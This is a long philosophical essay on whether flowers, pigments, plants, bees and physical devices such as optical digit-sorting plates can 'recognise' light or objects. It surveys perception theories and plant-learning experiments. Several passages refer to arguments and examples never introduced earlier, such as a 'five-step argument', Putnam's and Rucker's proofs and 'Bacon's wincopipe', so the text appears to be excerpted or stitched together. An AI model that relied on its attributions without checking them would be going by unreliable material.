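Charles Darwin and his son Francis found in 1880 that grass seedlings stopped bending toward light when small caps covered their tips, although the bending happens lower down. In the 1920s Frits Went showed that a hormone from the tip could produce the bend on its own. He cut the tips off oat seedlings and stood the tips on jelly until the hormone had soaked in. He then put a piece of the jelly on one side of a cut seedling in the dark. That side grew faster, and the seedling bent as if light were coming from the other side.

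Plants detect shade with a different receptor, phytochrome, which has two forms. Red light (about 660 nanometres) turns the first form into the second, and far-red light (about 730 nanometres) turns it back. Leaves absorb most red light for photosynthesis but let far-red light through or reflect it. The ratio of red to far-red is about 1.2 in open daylight and can fall to 0.1 under dense leaves. The second form holds back stem growth, so the stem grows longer as the ratio falls and less phytochrome stays in that form. Nearby leaves also reflect far-red light sideways, so a seedling can start to outgrow its neighbours before they shade it.

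### A detector with a job

The philosopher Mohan Matthen, in *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive*, defines sensing in a way that covers plants. A thing senses if it can be in states that

- come about through distinct parts that receive a stimulus and turn it into a signal,
- vary with the circumstances, and
- have the biological function of triggering the thing's normal response to those circumstances.

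The seedling meets all three conditions. So does a person who shivers in the cold, whether or not she notices that she is cold.

The pigment in a marigold petal absorbs blue light, as phototropin does, and the physics is much the same in both. But absorption by phototropin has the function of making the seedling's shoot grow towards the light. The petal pigment attracts bees with the light that leaves the petal, and the light it absorbs doesn't trigger any response by the plant. So absorption alone, which is all that the five-step argument starts from, can't be what makes the seedling a sensor of light.

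### Sensing something as separate

Matthen thinks perceiving takes more than responding. On his definition, a subject perceives a thing when it senses the thing as distinct from itself. When I feel a heavy ball in my hand, I feel something I'm holding up and could drop. When I hear a squeal outside the window, it seems to come from a place I could walk towards. He calls these "othering impressions" and argues that plants don't have them.

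Plants respond to things outside themselves, but responding to an external thing isn't the same as representing it as external. Darkness could make an animal sleepy, for example, without the animal sensing that it is dark. The philosopher Paco Calvo and the neuroscientist Karl Friston argued in 2017 that plants predict what is outside them, such as a stream of water or a herbivore. Matthen grants that a plant may begin a response before the water arrives, but denies that this requires the plant to represent where the water is.

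The Venus flytrap is a good test, because it seems to hunt. Its trap usually shuts when an insect touches its trigger hairs twice in quick succession. Matthen shows that three rules could produce this behaviour:

- If the trap is at rest and something moves a hair, go on alert.
- If the trap is on alert and something moves a hair, shut.
- If about 20 seconds pass on alert, go back to rest.

Nothing in these rules mentions an insect or where it is. A chemical that spreads quickly and then decays could carry them out.

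Roots look more purposeful. A root growing towards richer soil will grow round a stone in its way and carry on. If it followed only the rise in nutrients, it would get stuck, because every direction away from the stone might lead to poorer soil. Matthen points out that a root also follows moisture, gravity and pressure, and that growing tips constantly circle at random. Either these other cues or the circling could get the root past the stone without a map.

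Animals that travel to distant targets seem to need something like a map. Matthen describes an experiment in which Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman led a blind 31-month-old girl from her mother to a table, a basket and other objects in a room, bringing her back to her mother each time. The girl could then walk more or less straight from the table to the basket, a route she had never taken. Researchers disagree about whether honeybees have such maps, but Matthen finds the recent evidence for them compelling. He thinks bees have othering impressions whether or not they have maps, because they pick up food in distant places and carry it home.

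Matthen is persuasive about the flytrap, but his case against plant perception is weaker on comparisons over time. He cites a 2023 study in which wheat shoots responded to differences between stimuli over different timescales, yet later says there is no evidence that plants make comparisons over measured time. This doesn't undermine his main claim, because a plant could compare two readings of its own sensors without treating either as a sign of something elsewhere.

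It's also doubtful that recognition always needs an othering impression. A person can recognise a migraine coming on, though the migraine isn't distinct from her in the way a ball is. But light is outside the flower, so Matthen's requirement is at least relevant to the claim that the flower recognises it.

### Constancy

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge instead argues that perception begins with constancy, the ability to represent a thing as having the same colour, size or shape while the stimulation from it changes. The diner with the white plate had colour constancy. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his description of perception as "a sensory capacity for objectified representation" and contrasts it with merely registering information.

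Burge sets a stricter requirement than Matthen's account of sensing does. *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012) explains that, for Burge, representations can by their nature be correct or incorrect, and cannot be reduced to reliable causes, to information, or even to states with the biological function of varying with something. On this view, a phototropin that works perfectly still only registers light. In *Perception*, Burge also distinguishes perceptual representation from the kind that information theory describes, so he would reject any direct inference from the petal's half a bit to perception.

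Bees have colour constancy, the ability to recognise a colour when the lighting changes. In 1988 Annette Werner, Randolf Menzel and Christian Wehrhahn trained free-flying honeybees to find sugar water at one patch in a display of many colours. They then altered the mixture of ultraviolet, blue and green light falling on the display, which changed the light that every patch reflected. The bees mostly kept choosing the patch they had learned, which they should not have done if they were simply matching the incoming light to what they remembered. Their constancy is imperfect, as people's is, but it helps them find the same kind of flower in sun and in shade.

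If the light changes from white to yellow, the petal pigment absorbs less blue light, and no later process corrects for the change.

Phytochrome is a harder case. When a cloud passes, red and far-red light fade together, so their ratio hardly changes and the plant doesn't respond as if leaves were shading it. That looks like a simple constancy, because the response depends on the presence of other plants and not on how bright the day is. Burge could answer that the ratio is itself a feature of the light at the receptor, which the plant registers without representing any leaves. This seems right, but it makes constancy a less clean test than it first appears. A bee's eye also works by comparing different kinds of receptor, so the difference must lie in how later processing uses the comparison. One relevant difference is that a bee can use the result to pick out a particular patch among others,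 while the plant only grows taller.

### Paramecia and crumpled shirts

Jerry Fodor believed that minds work by means of inner representations, and critics asked why, in that case, he didn't attribute representations to paper clips. In *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), he answered with a test based on a distinction between "nomic" and non-nomic properties. A property is nomic if some law of nature applies to things because they have it. Light intensity is nomic, but being a crumpled shirt isn't, because crumpled shirts vary too much in material and shape for any law to cover them as crumpled shirts.

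Paramecia, which are single-celled pond creatures, swim away from bright light, and a law connecting light intensity to movement could explain everything they do. People sometimes iron a shirt because it is crumpled, but no law directly connects crumpled shirts to ironing. Fodor therefore concluded that the person's representation of the shirt as crumpled must come between the shirt and the ironing.

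The petal pigment fails this test because a photon's energy is nomic, meaning that it figures in laws of nature. The seedling seems to fail too, because blue light and the ratio of red to far-red light are also properties that physicists can measure and put into laws. Fodor groups organisms that simply move with the light together with thermostats. The bee looks more promising because "a flower of the kind that had nectar this morning", like "crumpled shirt", is not a term of physics.

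However, Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, argues that the test is circular. Paramecia usually retreat from the sun, and Campbell asks why we shouldn't say that they recognise it as the sun, and that a paramecium fleeing a lamp has mistaken the lamp for it. Being that particular star isn't a nomic property either. Fodor would say that light intensity explains the behaviour without any mention of the sun. But on his own account, the nomic properties of a shirt also cause the states that lead someone to iron it, so we should be able to explain people's behaviour by such properties too. To choose between the explanations, we would already have to know whether the organism has representations. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, also finds Fodor's arguments provocative but inconclusive, because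 there are counterexamples.

Fodor admitted he had no strict criterion but offered three signs. The first is that the organism says what it saw, which bees cannot do. The second is that many different physical stimuli produce the same behaviour. The third is that organisms with different information respond differently to the same stimulus.

Bees show both of the signs that don't need speech. In 2020 Cwyn Solvi and colleagues let bumblebees learn by touch, in the dark, whether cubes or spheres held sugar. When the bees could later see the shapes but not touch them, they preferred the kind that had held sugar, even though the look and feel of a cube have little in common as stimuli. Karl von Frisch had shown the third sign in honeybees by 1914, when he trained them to visit a blue card among grey ones by putting food on it. They kept choosing the blue card after he took the food away, whatever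 the shades of grey, so they weren't relying on brightness alone. Bees without that training had no reason to prefer it. These signs don't answer Campbell's objection in principle, but they separate the bee from the pigment, which can't learn.

### Getting it wrong

Recognition has to allow for mistakes. Some orchids look and smell so much like female bees that males try to mate with them. It's natural to say the male has mistaken the flower for a female. The orchid depends on this behavior because the male carries its pollen away.

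Dretske and Ruth Millikan both used the idea of function to explain why the bee's response to the orchid is a mistake and not just an unusual effect. A state whose function is to indicate something can fail to do so, much as a stopped clock gives the wrong time. The molecule in the petal doesn't have the function of indicating anything to the plant, so its excitation by an unusual photon isn't a mistake.

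A plant's receptors do have such a job. Suppose a gardener shines a far-red lamp on a seedling in an open field. The ratio of red to far-red light falls, and the seedling puts its energy into a long, thin stem, although it has no neighbours to outgrow. Has it made a mistake about its neighbours, or correctly registered that the ratio is low?

Dretske raised the same difficulty in 1986 about bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets steer them down and away from oxygen, which can kill them. If somebody moves the bacteria to the southern hemisphere, they swim up towards the surface. We could say that the magnets misrepresent where the safe water is, or that they correctly show the direction of magnetic north.

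For Millikan, the meaning of a reading depends on what the rest of the organism needs. The seedling's growth system benefits the plant in the normal way only if other leaves are competing for the light. The low reading therefore means that neighbours are near, and it is false under the gardener's lamp. Went's beheaded seedling is less clear, since he had removed the part that detects the light.

Dretske required more than a simple detector, because a simple detector always leaves the second, more modest reading available. If an animal can detect food in several ways and can learn new ones, no fixed list of stimuli covers everything that might put it in its "food" state. The only thing these stimuli have in common is that they are signs of food, so the state is about food and can be wrong about it. A bee that can learn almost any colour as a sign of nectar meets this condition.

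Bees can also adjust how carefully they choose. Lars Chittka and colleagues reported in 2003 that bumblebees took longer to choose between similar colours, and made fewer errors, when the wrong artificial flowers held bitter quinine instead of plain water. So the difference between right and wrong choices affects how the bee behaves, and isn't only the experimenters' interpretation.

On Dretske's account, then, a lot depends on whether plants can learn.

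### Dropped plants and trained peas

*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaves when something disturbs it. The panpsychist Gustav Fechner noticed in 1848 that the response weakens with repetition, according to *G. T. Fechner (1848): Plants as sentient living beings*. Psychologists call this habituation when it comes from learning to ignore a harmless stimulus, but learning is hard to distinguish from tiredness. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier's *Learning in Plants* describes an earlier experiment in which leaflets that had stopped closing for drops of water still closed when a finger touched them.

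Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014), in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, used a bigger disturbance, sliding potted plants down a rail so that each fell 15 centimetres onto foam. Fifty-six plants, half living in dim light and half in brighter light, went through seven sets of 60 drops in a single day. The leaves began to reopen after the first four to six drops, and by the end of the day they had stopped closing. Before the last set, the researchers shook each plant for five seconds, and the leaves folded again. When the drops resumed ten minutes later, the plants still did not respond to them.

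The plants in dim light habituated faster, which makes sense if closed leaves deprive them of light they can't spare. Their response was unchanged six days later. In a separate test, the researchers swapped the lighting and left plants undisturbed for 28 days, and the plants were still habituated afterwards.

Robert Biegler objected in 2017 that the plants might have been exhausted. Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski replied in *Plants learn and remember* (2017) that exhausted leaves couldn't have closed when the researchers shook them. That answers the simplest version of the objection, but a stronger stimulus might still move a partly tired leaf. A fresh plant closes fully for both a drop and a shake, so full closure can't show whether the two are equally strong. The retention after 28 days is harder to explain by exhaustion.

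Habituation is about the simplest kind of learning. *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016) reported a more advanced kind, like that of Pavlov's dogs. Pea seedlings grew in Y-shaped tubes in the dark. Three times a day for three days, a small fan blew down one arm for an hour before a blue light came on, and the two then overlapped for half an hour. For some plants the light was in the same arm as the fan, and for the others in the opposite arm. On the fourth day the plants reached the fork. The control plants got no stimulus, while the rest got only the fan, placed so that, based on their training, it predicted light in the arm where the light had not last been.

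All 19 control plants grew towards the last place where there had been light. Another 26 plants got the fan. In the group that had learned to expect light there, 62% grew towards it, and in the group that had learned the opposite, 69% grew away from it. This is a striking contrast with the controls, but only 17 of the 26 plants grew in the direction they had been trained to, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in twelve. So in this first experiment, the fan might just have disrupted the plants' growth towards the light. A second experiment gives some evidence against this, because when the training took place during the plants' night, only 20% grew towards the fan.

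Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the main experiment with more plants. An observer recorded which way each plant had grown without knowing how he had treated it.

| | Plants counted in 2016 (fan + control) | p value in 2016 | Plants counted by Markel (fan + control) | p value in Markel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and light in the same arm | 13 + 10 | 0.0027 | 61 + 60 | 0.335 |
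| Fan and light in opposite arms | 13 + 9 | 0.0017 | 42 + 40 | 0.387 |

The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large between fan and control plants if the fan had no effect. Markel found no sign of learning. His control plants had only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light, whereas all the control plants in the original study had done so. About 40% of his plants grew too fast or too slowly to count, and he had to use a different variety of pea.

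Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that if the light didn't reliably steer the plants, the plants had nothing to associate the fan with. Gagliano's team suspected that stray light had leaked between tubes in Markel's smaller chamber. In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, Markel compared images from the two experiments and noted that the blue lights in the tubes were the only light in either chamber, apart from the experimenters' red headlamps.

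Gagliano and colleagues are right that Markel's experiment couldn't have detected the learning they describe unless the peas followed the light. But this also means that nobody has independently confirmed the first requirement of their own experiment, that peas always follow the last hour of light after days of it switching sides. Until somebody does, the pea result is too weak to support much. *Debunking a myth*, a sceptical paper co-written by the plant biologist Lincoln Taiz, cites a review that found that no positive result from earlier studies, most of them from the 1960s, had been replicated.

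Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, kept plants on a repeating cycle of two days with light and one without. Within about 15 days, the plants were moving more in the dark hours before a day with light than before a day without. The researchers also changed the length of the days to check whether the plants were following elapsed time, and concluded that they were keeping track of the number of lit periods. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, also from 2025, paired ultrasound with drought and reported that one stimulus alone later set off the gene activity typical of the other. Both results need replication as much as the pea result did.

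### Plant minds and animal standards

Taiz and several colleagues argued in 2019 that plants aren't conscious, because consciousness requires a structurally complex brain and plants have nothing like one. According to Mongabay's *Are plants conscious* (2019), Gagliano replied that scientists can't uncritically judge plants by criteria drawn from animals. Calvo and his allies add that plants send electrical signals through their tissues, and that these signals might serve some of the functions that nerves serve in animals.

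Since then the two sides have come to agree about many of the facts. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, a review from September 2026, gives the example of thale cress, a small weed. When the plant is wounded, waves of calcium travel to distant leaves and switch on their defences. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about whether to call it cognition or sophisticated physiology without a mind. The review describes the whole dispute as mostly about what to call such responses. That is fair for the calcium waves but not for the peas, where people disagree about what the plants did.

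Anaesthetics raise a similar problem. *Plant cognition after Darwin*, from June 2026, reports that plants are sensitive to them and compares this with studies used to argue that fish are sentient. But anaesthetics can affect cells in many ways, so a plant that stops moving under one needn't have lost consciousness, and the same test could mean different things in a fish and in a plant.

Gagliano's complaint is a strong objection to requiring a brain, because if having a brain is part of the definition, no experiment on a plant could ever count in its favour. Matthen makes a related complaint about Aristotle, who denied that plants could sense, and the Jain philosopher Jinabhadra, who apparently attributed all five senses to them. Matthen thinks both went wrong by asking whether plants have the senses that animals have. Plants can detect gravity, for example, which isn't one of the five senses.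 When the stem tips over, small bodies sink to the bottom of a cell and set off a signal.

The complaint has less force against the other criteria because none of them mentions neurons. A plant that took novel shortcuts or learned new signs of light would satisfy some of them without a brain. Matthen also explains that plants would do without othering impressions because they grow in place and can rely on the state of their own sensors, whereas animals have to find their way to food and back. Critics might still define perceiving as whatever helps an organism live its own kind of life, but they would then need another word for what the bee does and the seedling doesn't.

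The objection is that organisms that solve problems differently from animals deserve fair treatment. It doesn't apply to the petal pigment, which doesn't use the light it absorbs to solve any problem for the plant. Matthen developed his account of sensing with plants in mind, and it is the most plant-friendly definition here, but it still excludes the pigment.

### Where each case stands

| Requirement | Pigment in a petal | Seedling bending to light | Bee finding a flower |
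|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated detector with a fitting response | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensing something as distinct from oneself | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Constancy | No | No, though shade detection comes close | Yes |
| Response to features outside the laws of nature | No | Probably not | Probably, if the test works |
| Possibility of error | No | Yes for Millikan, doubtful for Dretske | Yes |

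The bee recognises the flower on any reasonable account, and the seedling senses light without clearly perceiving it. Some flowers sense light too. Bacon's wincopipe opens and closes with the light and the weather, which requires receptors that start a response. So "the flower senses the light" can be literally true, but because of the plant's receptors and the growth or movement they control.

The mimosa that stopped folding its leaves may be the closest a plant comes to recognition. If Gagliano and colleagues are right, it treated the drop as familiar and the shake as new. The plant could also make a mistake, for instance by leaving its leaves open when a grazing animal jolted it just as the rail had. Together, these abilities would meet the definition of recognition. But the plant needed dozens of falls to reach that point, whereas the pigment in a petal is no different after its thousandth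 photon than after its first, unless the light has damaged it.

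## Recognition by things that are not alive

Chemists say that one molecule recognises another when it binds that molecule much more readily than it binds similar ones. Neither molecule has to be alive, or to learn anything, as the mimosa may have. If chemists use the word literally, a pigment that absorbs blue light and lets red light through might also recognise blue light.

### A cavity in the shape of a drug

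Theophylline, an asthma drug, differs from caffeine at only one point, where theophylline has a hydrogen atom and caffeine has a bulkier methyl group. In 1993 Klaus Mosbach's group at Lund University made a plastic that binds theophylline far more strongly than caffeine. The method, molecular imprinting, works like this:

1. Small building blocks gather round theophylline molecules in a liquid and form weak bonds with them.
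2. The building blocks join up into a rigid plastic with the theophylline trapped inside.
3. Chemists wash the theophylline out. This leaves cavities of the right shape, with groups on their walls in the right places to bond with it.
4. Theophylline that arrives later fits the cavities and sticks. Caffeine's methyl group gets in the way, so caffeine soon drifts off again.

A molecule's dissociation constant, K, is the concentration at which it fills half the cavities. At concentration c, it fills c ÷ (c + K) of them. Suppose K is 1 for theophylline and 100 for caffeine. At a concentration of 1, theophylline on its own fills half the cavities and caffeine on its own fills about 1%. But caffeine on its own also fills half of them when its concentration is 100.

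It's hard to say that the plastic has mistaken caffeine for theophylline, because the same formula describes what happens in both cases. Mosbach's group wanted to use the plastic to measure drugs in blood. If caffeine in a patient's blood caused a false reading, the doctor who believed it would be making the mistake.

"Molecular recognition" is probably best read as a technical term for selective binding. The cavities fit theophylline because they formed through earlier contact with it, which sounds a little like recognising something met before. But an old shoe fits its owner better than anyone else because her foot has shaped it, and the shoe doesn't recognise her foot. A pigment could recognise blue light in a similar technical sense, but that would only mean that it absorbs blue light and not red.

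### A bucket that helped tell "zero" from "one"

Some lifeless things do more than bind or absorb selectively. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka of the University of Sussex used water to help a computer tell two spoken words apart. *List of Physical Visualizations* describes their "liquid brain" as a transparent tank on an overhead projector, with four LEGO motors to shake the water. Fernando and Sojakka turned recordings of someone saying "zero" and "one" into signals for the motors, filmed the ripples, and fed the film to a perceptron, a very simple program that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and gives one answer if the total exceeds a threshold and the other if it doesn't.

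Training adjusted only the perceptron's weights, not the water, until the perceptron's answers matched the labels on the recordings. Maksymov (2023), in *Analogue and Physical Reservoir Computing Using Water Waves*, explains that this is typical of reservoir computing, in which a complicated system spreads an input out into a rich pattern and only the readout, here the perceptron, needs training. Ripples from the start of a word are still crossing the tank when ripples from the end begin, so a single frame of film contains traces of both.

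The perceptron classified about 99% of the recordings correctly with the water and about 75% without it. It had trained on these same recordings, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would classify new ones.

An easier task shows more clearly what the water contributes. The perceptron has to output "yes" when exactly one of two motors is running. Suppose it receives only the on/off signals, with weights a and b and threshold t. It must output "yes" for either motor alone, so a and b must each be greater than t. It must output "no" when both are off, so t can't be below zero. But then a + b is also greater than t, and the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both are on. The ripples make the task possible because waves from the two motors interfere, so the picture they make together isn't the sum of the two separate pictures. The perceptron can give a negative weight to a spot that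 is bright only when both motors run.

So the water contributed to the computation, unlike the petal in Putnam's proof, but it didn't sort the words. If Fernando and Sojakka had trained a second perceptron to judge from the same film whether the speaker had a cold, the ripples would have been the same. One could reply that a retina doesn't recognise faces by itself either, and that the tank, camera and perceptron together recognised the words. This is reasonable, but it makes the water only one part of a recogniser, and the perceptron Fernando and Sojakka had trained was the part that distinguished "zero" from "one".

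### Plates that sort digits

Lin, Rivenson and colleagues (2018), in *All-Optical Machine Learning Using Diffractive Deep Neural Networks*, built the results of training into the material that the light passes through. They printed five plastic layers, each 8 centimetres square, and stacked them 3 centimetres apart. The thickness of each layer varies from one tiny region to the next, and thicker regions delay the light more. The delayed waves spread out and interfere at each successive layer. Behind the last layer are ten detector regions, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the region with the strongest signal gives the answer.

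Before the layers were printed, a computer chose the thicknesses. It simulated about 55,000 handwritten digits passing through the layers and repeatedly adjusted the thicknesses so that more of the light would reach the correct detector. Once printed, the layers needed no power apart from the beam, a form of radiation between microwaves and infrared.

The accuracy usually quoted for this device, 91.75%, comes from a simulation with 10,000 new digits. Lin and colleagues tested the printed version on only 50 digits, all of which the simulation had classified correctly, and it got 88% of them right. It would probably have done worse on an unselected set. *Class-specific Differential Detection in Diffractive Optical Neural Networks Improves Inference Accuracy* (2019) reports 97.18% for an improved design.

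Physical devices now match those early simulations. In *Volumetric optical scattering neural networks*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a transparent block they made that is smaller than a grain of salt. It contains 376,320 tiny cubes of two kinds, which differ so little that each one barely disturbs the light. Together, the cubes directed light from 95.8% of 10,000 test digits to the right region. The researchers calculate that light passes through the block in less than a trillionth of a second.

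It's easier to see how such sorting works in a silver surface made by Vonk, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Broadband, compact, and training-free optical processors for parallel image classification*. They averaged the images of zeros in a training set, and did the same for the ones. They then gave the surface ripples that send light in one direction where zeros usually have ink, and in another where ones usually do. An image of a zero falls mostly on the zero ripples, so most of the redirected light goes in the direction assigned to zeros. The surface classified 99.9% of zeros and 99.8% of ones correctly, but a version for all ten digits was only 76% accurate.

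### The plate and the petal

A petal also scatters and absorbs light in a lawful way that depends on its structure. If somebody shone images of digits through a petal and trained a perceptron on the light that came out, the petal might make the digits easier for the perceptron to tell apart, as the bucket did with words.

Nobody has shaped a petal to send light from a seven to one place and light from an eight to another. In a related task, Luo and colleagues found that shuffling or reversing their trained structure largely destroyed its ability to send light where they wanted it. Turning a petal over would also change where the light goes, but this would not be an error, because nobody has assigned the digits to places.

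Natural selection has shaped petals to be conspicuous, not to sort the light that reaches them. A petal can fail to be conspicuous without misidentifying that light, just as a faded shop sign can fail to attract customers without misidentifying the daylight that falls on it. One could call the bee the petal's readout, since a bee does sort the light that petals send out, but then the bee is doing the recognising.

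Luo and colleagues' block sent the light from about 420 of the 10,000 digits to the wrong region. That light followed the same equations as the rest. These results count as mistakes because the researchers had assigned a digit to each region (Lerchner's point about interpreters) and because whoever wrote a sloppy 4 meant it as a 4. The block therefore meets the requirement that recognition could be mistaken, but by a standard that people set.

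### Doing the same job as a clerk

Perhaps an object can recognise something even if its standard of correctness comes from people. We already call kitchen scales wrong if they show 900 grams for a kilo of flour, although the error makes no difference to the scales. A postal clerk who reads postcodes and a plastic plate that sorts digits do the same job. If recognising a 7 means doing that job, it shouldn't matter whether neurons or plastic do it.

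The plate does only part of the task. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a camera chip recorded the light, and the researchers added up the brightness in each of the ten regions and took the region with the largest total as the answer. Each point on the chip, like a separate photodiode, registers only the light it receives. The clerk can also do things the whole apparatus can't, such as checking a smudged digit against the name of the town.

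Still, the block, the camera and the comparison together seem to recognise digits in a thin sense, even though nothing in the apparatus is alive and probably nothing in it feels anything. This concession doesn't extend to the petal's pigment, because anyone who argues from sameness of function has to name the job that the pigment and the clerk both do.

### Cognition all the way down

The biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett would apply mental language much more widely than most biologists do. *Cognition all the way down* (Levin and Dennett 2020) points out that biologists explain cells by what their mechanisms are for, yet deny that this commits them to attributing any purposes or understanding to the cells.

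Their case is partly practical. According to the summary *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), they argue that cells process information well enough to "decide" where to go and which other cells to stick to, and that bioengineers who treat them as "dumb bricks" will fail to grow working organs. For example, if a tadpole's facial features are in the wrong places, they move to roughly the right ones as it turns into a frog. Someone who thinks of the tissue as aiming at a normal face can predict this for many different starting positions without following every cell.

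Usefulness is a sensible test, but the pigment molecule fails it. Saying that the molecule is looking for blue light predicts only what a chemist could already read off a graph of the colours it absorbs. Levin and Dennett set limits even for cells, comparing them to idiot savants. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose measuring biological intelligence by how efficiently a system searches for solutions to a problem, and a pigment molecule doesn't appear to search for anything.

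Another argument is that no sharp line separates chemistry from cognition, because brains evolved from cells, and cells from simpler chemistry, in small steps. In an interview with Thought Economics, Levin went further and defended the view that cognition is older than life and that living things emerged as a way to expand it.

Oil drops that find their way through mazes seem to be borderline cases of recognition. In one well-known version, acid seeps into the maze from the exit, and a drop placed at the entrance moves towards it by the shortest route. But the acid has already spread through every passage and is more concentrated closer to the exit, so the drop only has to move towards higher concentrations. People may reasonably disagree about whether this is recognition. Recognition, like fluency in French, has no sharp boundary, but that doesn't mean that everything is capable of it to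 some degree.

### Numbers that sort themselves

Levin has also looked for traces of intelligence in a few lines of computer code. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, modified standard methods for sorting a list of numbers so that each number follows its own copy of the rules, instead of one program controlling the whole list. In their version of "bubble sort", for example, a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, and with its right neighbour if it is larger. They define intelligence as skill in reaching a goal despite obstacles, and a goal as a state that a system has some ability to reach despite a range of challenges.

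Zhang and colleagues then froze some of the numbers so that they couldn't move when the rules required it. The lists sometimes became less orderly for a while and then more orderly than before, as a driver may head away from home to get round a closed road. They call this delayed gratification. Their measure of it in bubble sort rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three, although another method, selection sort, showed no clear trend. They contrast it with William James's example of two magnets separated by a piece of wood. The magnets press against the wood and never go round it, so they fail the test, although Bacon counted magnets among the things that perceive.

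In another experiment, the researchers mixed numbers that followed different rules. No number could detect which rule its neighbours followed, yet numbers with the same rule tended to cluster during sorting. The table compares the highest share of neighbours with matching rules with the share in control lists, where the two "rules" were the same.

| Rules in the list | Mixed list | Control list |
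|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that because selection sort takes fewer moves, the numbers that follow it arrive first and end up side by side. This fits the finding that the effect is smallest for the two rules that are about equally fast.

A forum post, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, relays a criticism by the podcaster Brett Hall. He objects that once every number moves independently, the researchers are studying a crowd of simple agents rather than the familiar algorithms. He adds that people have known since John Conway's Game of Life in 1970 that simple local rules can produce surprising patterns. This criticism seems right about the bunching, but it's less effective against delayed gratification, which Zhang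 and colleagues also found in the ordinary, centrally controlled versions of the algorithms.

Delayed gratification has a different problem, which is that the term could also describe a river. A river that meets a ridge may run inland for miles before it reaches the sea, and more ridges would mean more detours. If the sea counts as the river's goal, the river delays gratification too. The bunching is almost a counterexample to the claim about the flower, because similar items end up next to each other although nothing in the list recognises the similarity.

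### Having something to lose

A printed plate lasts just as long whether it sorts digits well or badly. Some philosophers and biologists think this is why it doesn't really recognise the digits.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela tied cognition to life. They described a living cell as "autopoietic", or self-producing, because its chemical reactions make its membrane and enzymes, which keep the reactions going. Maturana concluded in 1970 that living is a process of cognition. The philosopher Evan Thompson developed the idea in *Mind in Life* (2007) with the example of bacteria that swim towards sugar. Sugar has value as food only in relation to a creature that needs it to stay alive.

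Self-production alone seems too crude to supply a standard for recognition, since a bacterium either keeps itself going or dies. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that an organism must also detect that things are getting worse and respond while it still can. Thompson accepts this addition, which allows a bacterium to do better or worse while still alive.

On this view the cells of a petal have standards of their own, but a pigment molecule inside one doesn't, because the cell makes the molecule, which doesn't repair itself. A whole plant would count as cognitive, which neither Matthen nor Burge would accept. They could fairly object that "cognition" here covers much more than perceiving, so even if every living thing has it, not every living thing recognises flowers or light.

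### Selection and learning

Antibodies suggest that a standard doesn't have to come from a designer. In rheumatic fever, antibodies that the body made against bacteria also bind to proteins in the patient's heart. This binding follows the laws of chemistry, just as caffeine's binding to the plastic does. But it makes sense to call it a mistake, because natural selection gave antibodies the function of marking invaders. An antibody isn't alive and has no interests of its own, but the mistake can harm the patient.

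Selection doesn't always have this result. In 1994 Robert Jenison and colleagues produced strands of RNA that bind theophylline over 10,000 times more tightly than caffeine. They started with a huge number of random strands, kept the ones that stuck to theophylline, threw away the ones that caffeine could dislodge, copied the rest and repeated the process. A strand that binds caffeine fails only by the chemists' standard.

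However, recognition can't depend only on where a standard originally came from. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for their own purposes, yet a sheepdog recognises sheep. How a thing responds to its mistakes may matter more, and some devices are beginning to correct theirs. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of physical neural networks, distinguishes designs that a computer optimises in advance, like Lin and colleagues' layers, from reservoirs like the bucket and from materials that learn by changing physically. In *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training*, Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim (2025) trained a light-based neural network on its own chip. The chip calculated how its settings should change to reduce its errors, and on two classification tasks it did as well as an ideal digital model.

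The researchers still had to supply the right answers. But a child also learns from her parents which flowers are daisies, and she does recognise them. So learning a standard from others doesn't rule out recognition, even in a full sense. Unlike the chip, which depends on its trainers for every correction, the child can later find mistakes that nobody has pointed out, for instance by noticing that one of her "daisies" has the wrong leaves.

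A machine could have more independence than that. A solar-powered rover could learn to tell sunlit ground from pale sand in the shade, because its battery runs down whenever it parks on the sand. The falling charge corrects its mistakes, so no one has to label anything. It's hard to see why the rover would have to build or repair itself to be wrong about where the sun is shining, though Thompson could object that it does neither. A pigment molecule doesn't need light the way the rover does. If anything, it lasts longer in the dark, because light gradually damages it.

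## Whether the claim says anything if everything recognises

The rover differs from the pigment molecule because it can be harmed by being wrong about light. Using "recognise" for every case in which one thing affects another erases that difference. Light striking a flower would then be recognition, and so would hail striking a greenhouse. Critics of such broad claims object that the word becomes meaningless, that it explains nothing, or that the disagreement is only about a word. These objections are separate, and a claim can survive one but fail another.

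### A word for everything

When Rucker posted his proof that everything is conscious and alive, a reader called Russell replied that the proof only made "conscious" and "alive" useless, since people need those words to distinguish themselves from rocks. Rucker answered that he wasn't seriously asking anyone to give up the ordinary meanings. He agreed that the distinction is useful, but thought that arguing it away was also useful and much less often attempted.

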